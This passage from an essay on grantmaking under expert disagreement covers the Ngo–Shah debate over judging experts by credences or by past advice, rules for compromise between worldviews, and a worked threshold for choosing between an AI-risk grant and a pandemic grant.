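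Ngo gave credences a low score partly because top experts are often badly calibrated even when they understand their field deeply. People who get things done may also have reasons to sound sure, such as persuading others to work with them. Shah agreed that nobody should choose experts by calculating Brier scores. When he talked about judging beliefs, he meant assessing how reasonable they were overall, given what other people thought at the time. Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky's old forecasts was much closer to this than to calculating Brier scores.

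Ngo and Shah disagreed most about how easy it is to judge past advice. Ngo thought it was fairly easy in Yudkowsky's case, since the main result was that people began technical work on alignment much earlier, which both considered good. Shah thought the effect was probably positive but saw several complications. Some machine learning researchers had dismissed AI risk because they found Yudkowsky off-putting. Others might have taken up alignment without him, since Bostrom would plausibly still have published *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell would still have given talks. Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric might also have drawn people to the wrong problems.

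By the end, Ngo and Shah were closer than their scores suggest. Ngo was happy for people to spend a lot of time checking experts' beliefs, provided they remembered that this was a proxy. He also accepted that beliefs and reasoning help separate good advisers from lucky ones. Shah agreed that a reliable measure of past advice would be a better sign than accuracy, but thought it extremely hard to get. He seems right about the difficulty, at least for a funder outside the field, who can look up an expert's predictions much more easily than she can work out what would have happened if people had ignored the expert.

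### Objections to the policy approach

Ngo accepts that advice is harder to score than predictions. If someone advises you about a dozen fields and you enter only one, you never learn whether the rest of the advice was good, whereas you can check a dozen predictions whatever you do. You may also learn little from the results you do see. If 60% of a good adviser's recommended grants succeed and 40% of a poor adviser's do, three successes out of three are only about 3.4 times as likely with the good adviser as with the poor one.

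The approach also leaves open how advisers should reach a compromise, and the choice of rule can matter more than the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users give moral worldviews seats in an imaginary parliament and then divide money among hypothetical charitable projects. The research group filled one parliament with a mix of worldviews based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, then tried different rules while keeping the seats and the nine projects the same.

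| Rule | Projects it favoured |
|---|---|
| Follow the worldview with the most support | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Maximise average value across worldviews | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes |
| Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation | One of the widest spreads across causes |

These worldviews disagree about morality, whereas the grantmaker's experts may disagree only about facts. But she would still have to choose a rule, and the result of bargaining would depend on contested estimates. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed scale of one project by ten, Nash bargaining came to favour that project, while approval voting still did not.

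Giving each expert a fixed budget is simpler but can waste money. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, imagines a funder who spends the same amount on each cause every year. If there are many good AI projects and few good pandemic projects this year, and the reverse next year, the funder would achieve more for both causes by moving money to AI this year and back to pandemics next year. Advisers could agree to trade, but Sempere objects that the terms would depend on arbitrary things such as negotiating skill and stubbornness. He would rather estimate the causes' relative value directly, though he admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

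Ngo concedes that ideal bargaining would require advisers to understand one another very well, which his approach was supposed to avoid. Advisers might also make threats or misstate their priorities. He answers that people find fair compromise intuitive and can manage simple negotiations over a handful of decisions. This is plausible for dividing a budget, but it doesn't tell the grantmaker what share each expert should start with. Shah points out that changing an expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would still move 20% of her resources, so she still needs a way to set it.

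Another critic thought Ngo should look more closely at why worldviews disagree before combining their recommendations. Most worldviews include strong claims about only a few things, so two of them are often compatible except on a specific point. When they do conflict, it may be most honest to say that one of them is wrong and that you don't yet know which. Ngo agreed that examining the reasons is better when people can do it, but the grantmaker may have to decide before that work is done.

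### When the number decides the choice

Suppose the grantmaker can fund either an AI grant or a pandemic grant at the same cost. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone and *q* the chance that a pandemic does, and treat the two as independent. The AI grant removes a fraction *a* of the AI risk, and the pandemic grant removes a fraction *b* of the pandemic risk. The AI grant does more to raise the overall chance of survival if:

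*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > (*b* ÷ *a*) × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 1% and the pandemic grant removes ten times as large a fraction of its risk, she should choose the AI grant when *p* is above about 9%.

| Her estimate of AI risk | Better grant | How many times better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pandemic | 1.9 |
| 24% | AI | 3.1 |
| 52% | AI | 11 |
| 99% | AI | 980 |

If she gives the expert at 99% a weight of 0.2 and the expert at 5% the rest, she arrives at 24%. With a weight of 0.5 on each, she arrives at 52%. She funds the AI grant in both cases, and would do so at any weight above about 0.04 on the expert at 99%. Her choice therefore depends on whether she takes that expert seriously at all, and hardly on the exact weight.

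This changes if the expert whose credence is 99% also thinks AI grants barely work. Ngo made this objection to Shah's pandemic example, arguing that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger without his estimate of how much funding could reduce it. Suppose the first expert thinks the AI grant is only a thousandth as effective as the second expert does. The pandemic grant is then slightly better than the AI grant on the first expert's view and nearly twice as good on the second's. But if the grantmaker averages their estimates of the risk and of the AI grant's effectiveness separately, the AI grant looks about five times better, and she would fund it even though neither expert recommends it.

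Credences matter most when the options are few, the experts agree about how well each would work, and their estimates of the risk fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and least when every plausible estimate favours the same grant. If the AI grant removed ten times as large a fraction of its risk as the pandemic grant did, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%. Experts who put the AI risk at 5% and 99% would then both recommend the AI grant, and she could fund it without deciding how much weight to give either of them.
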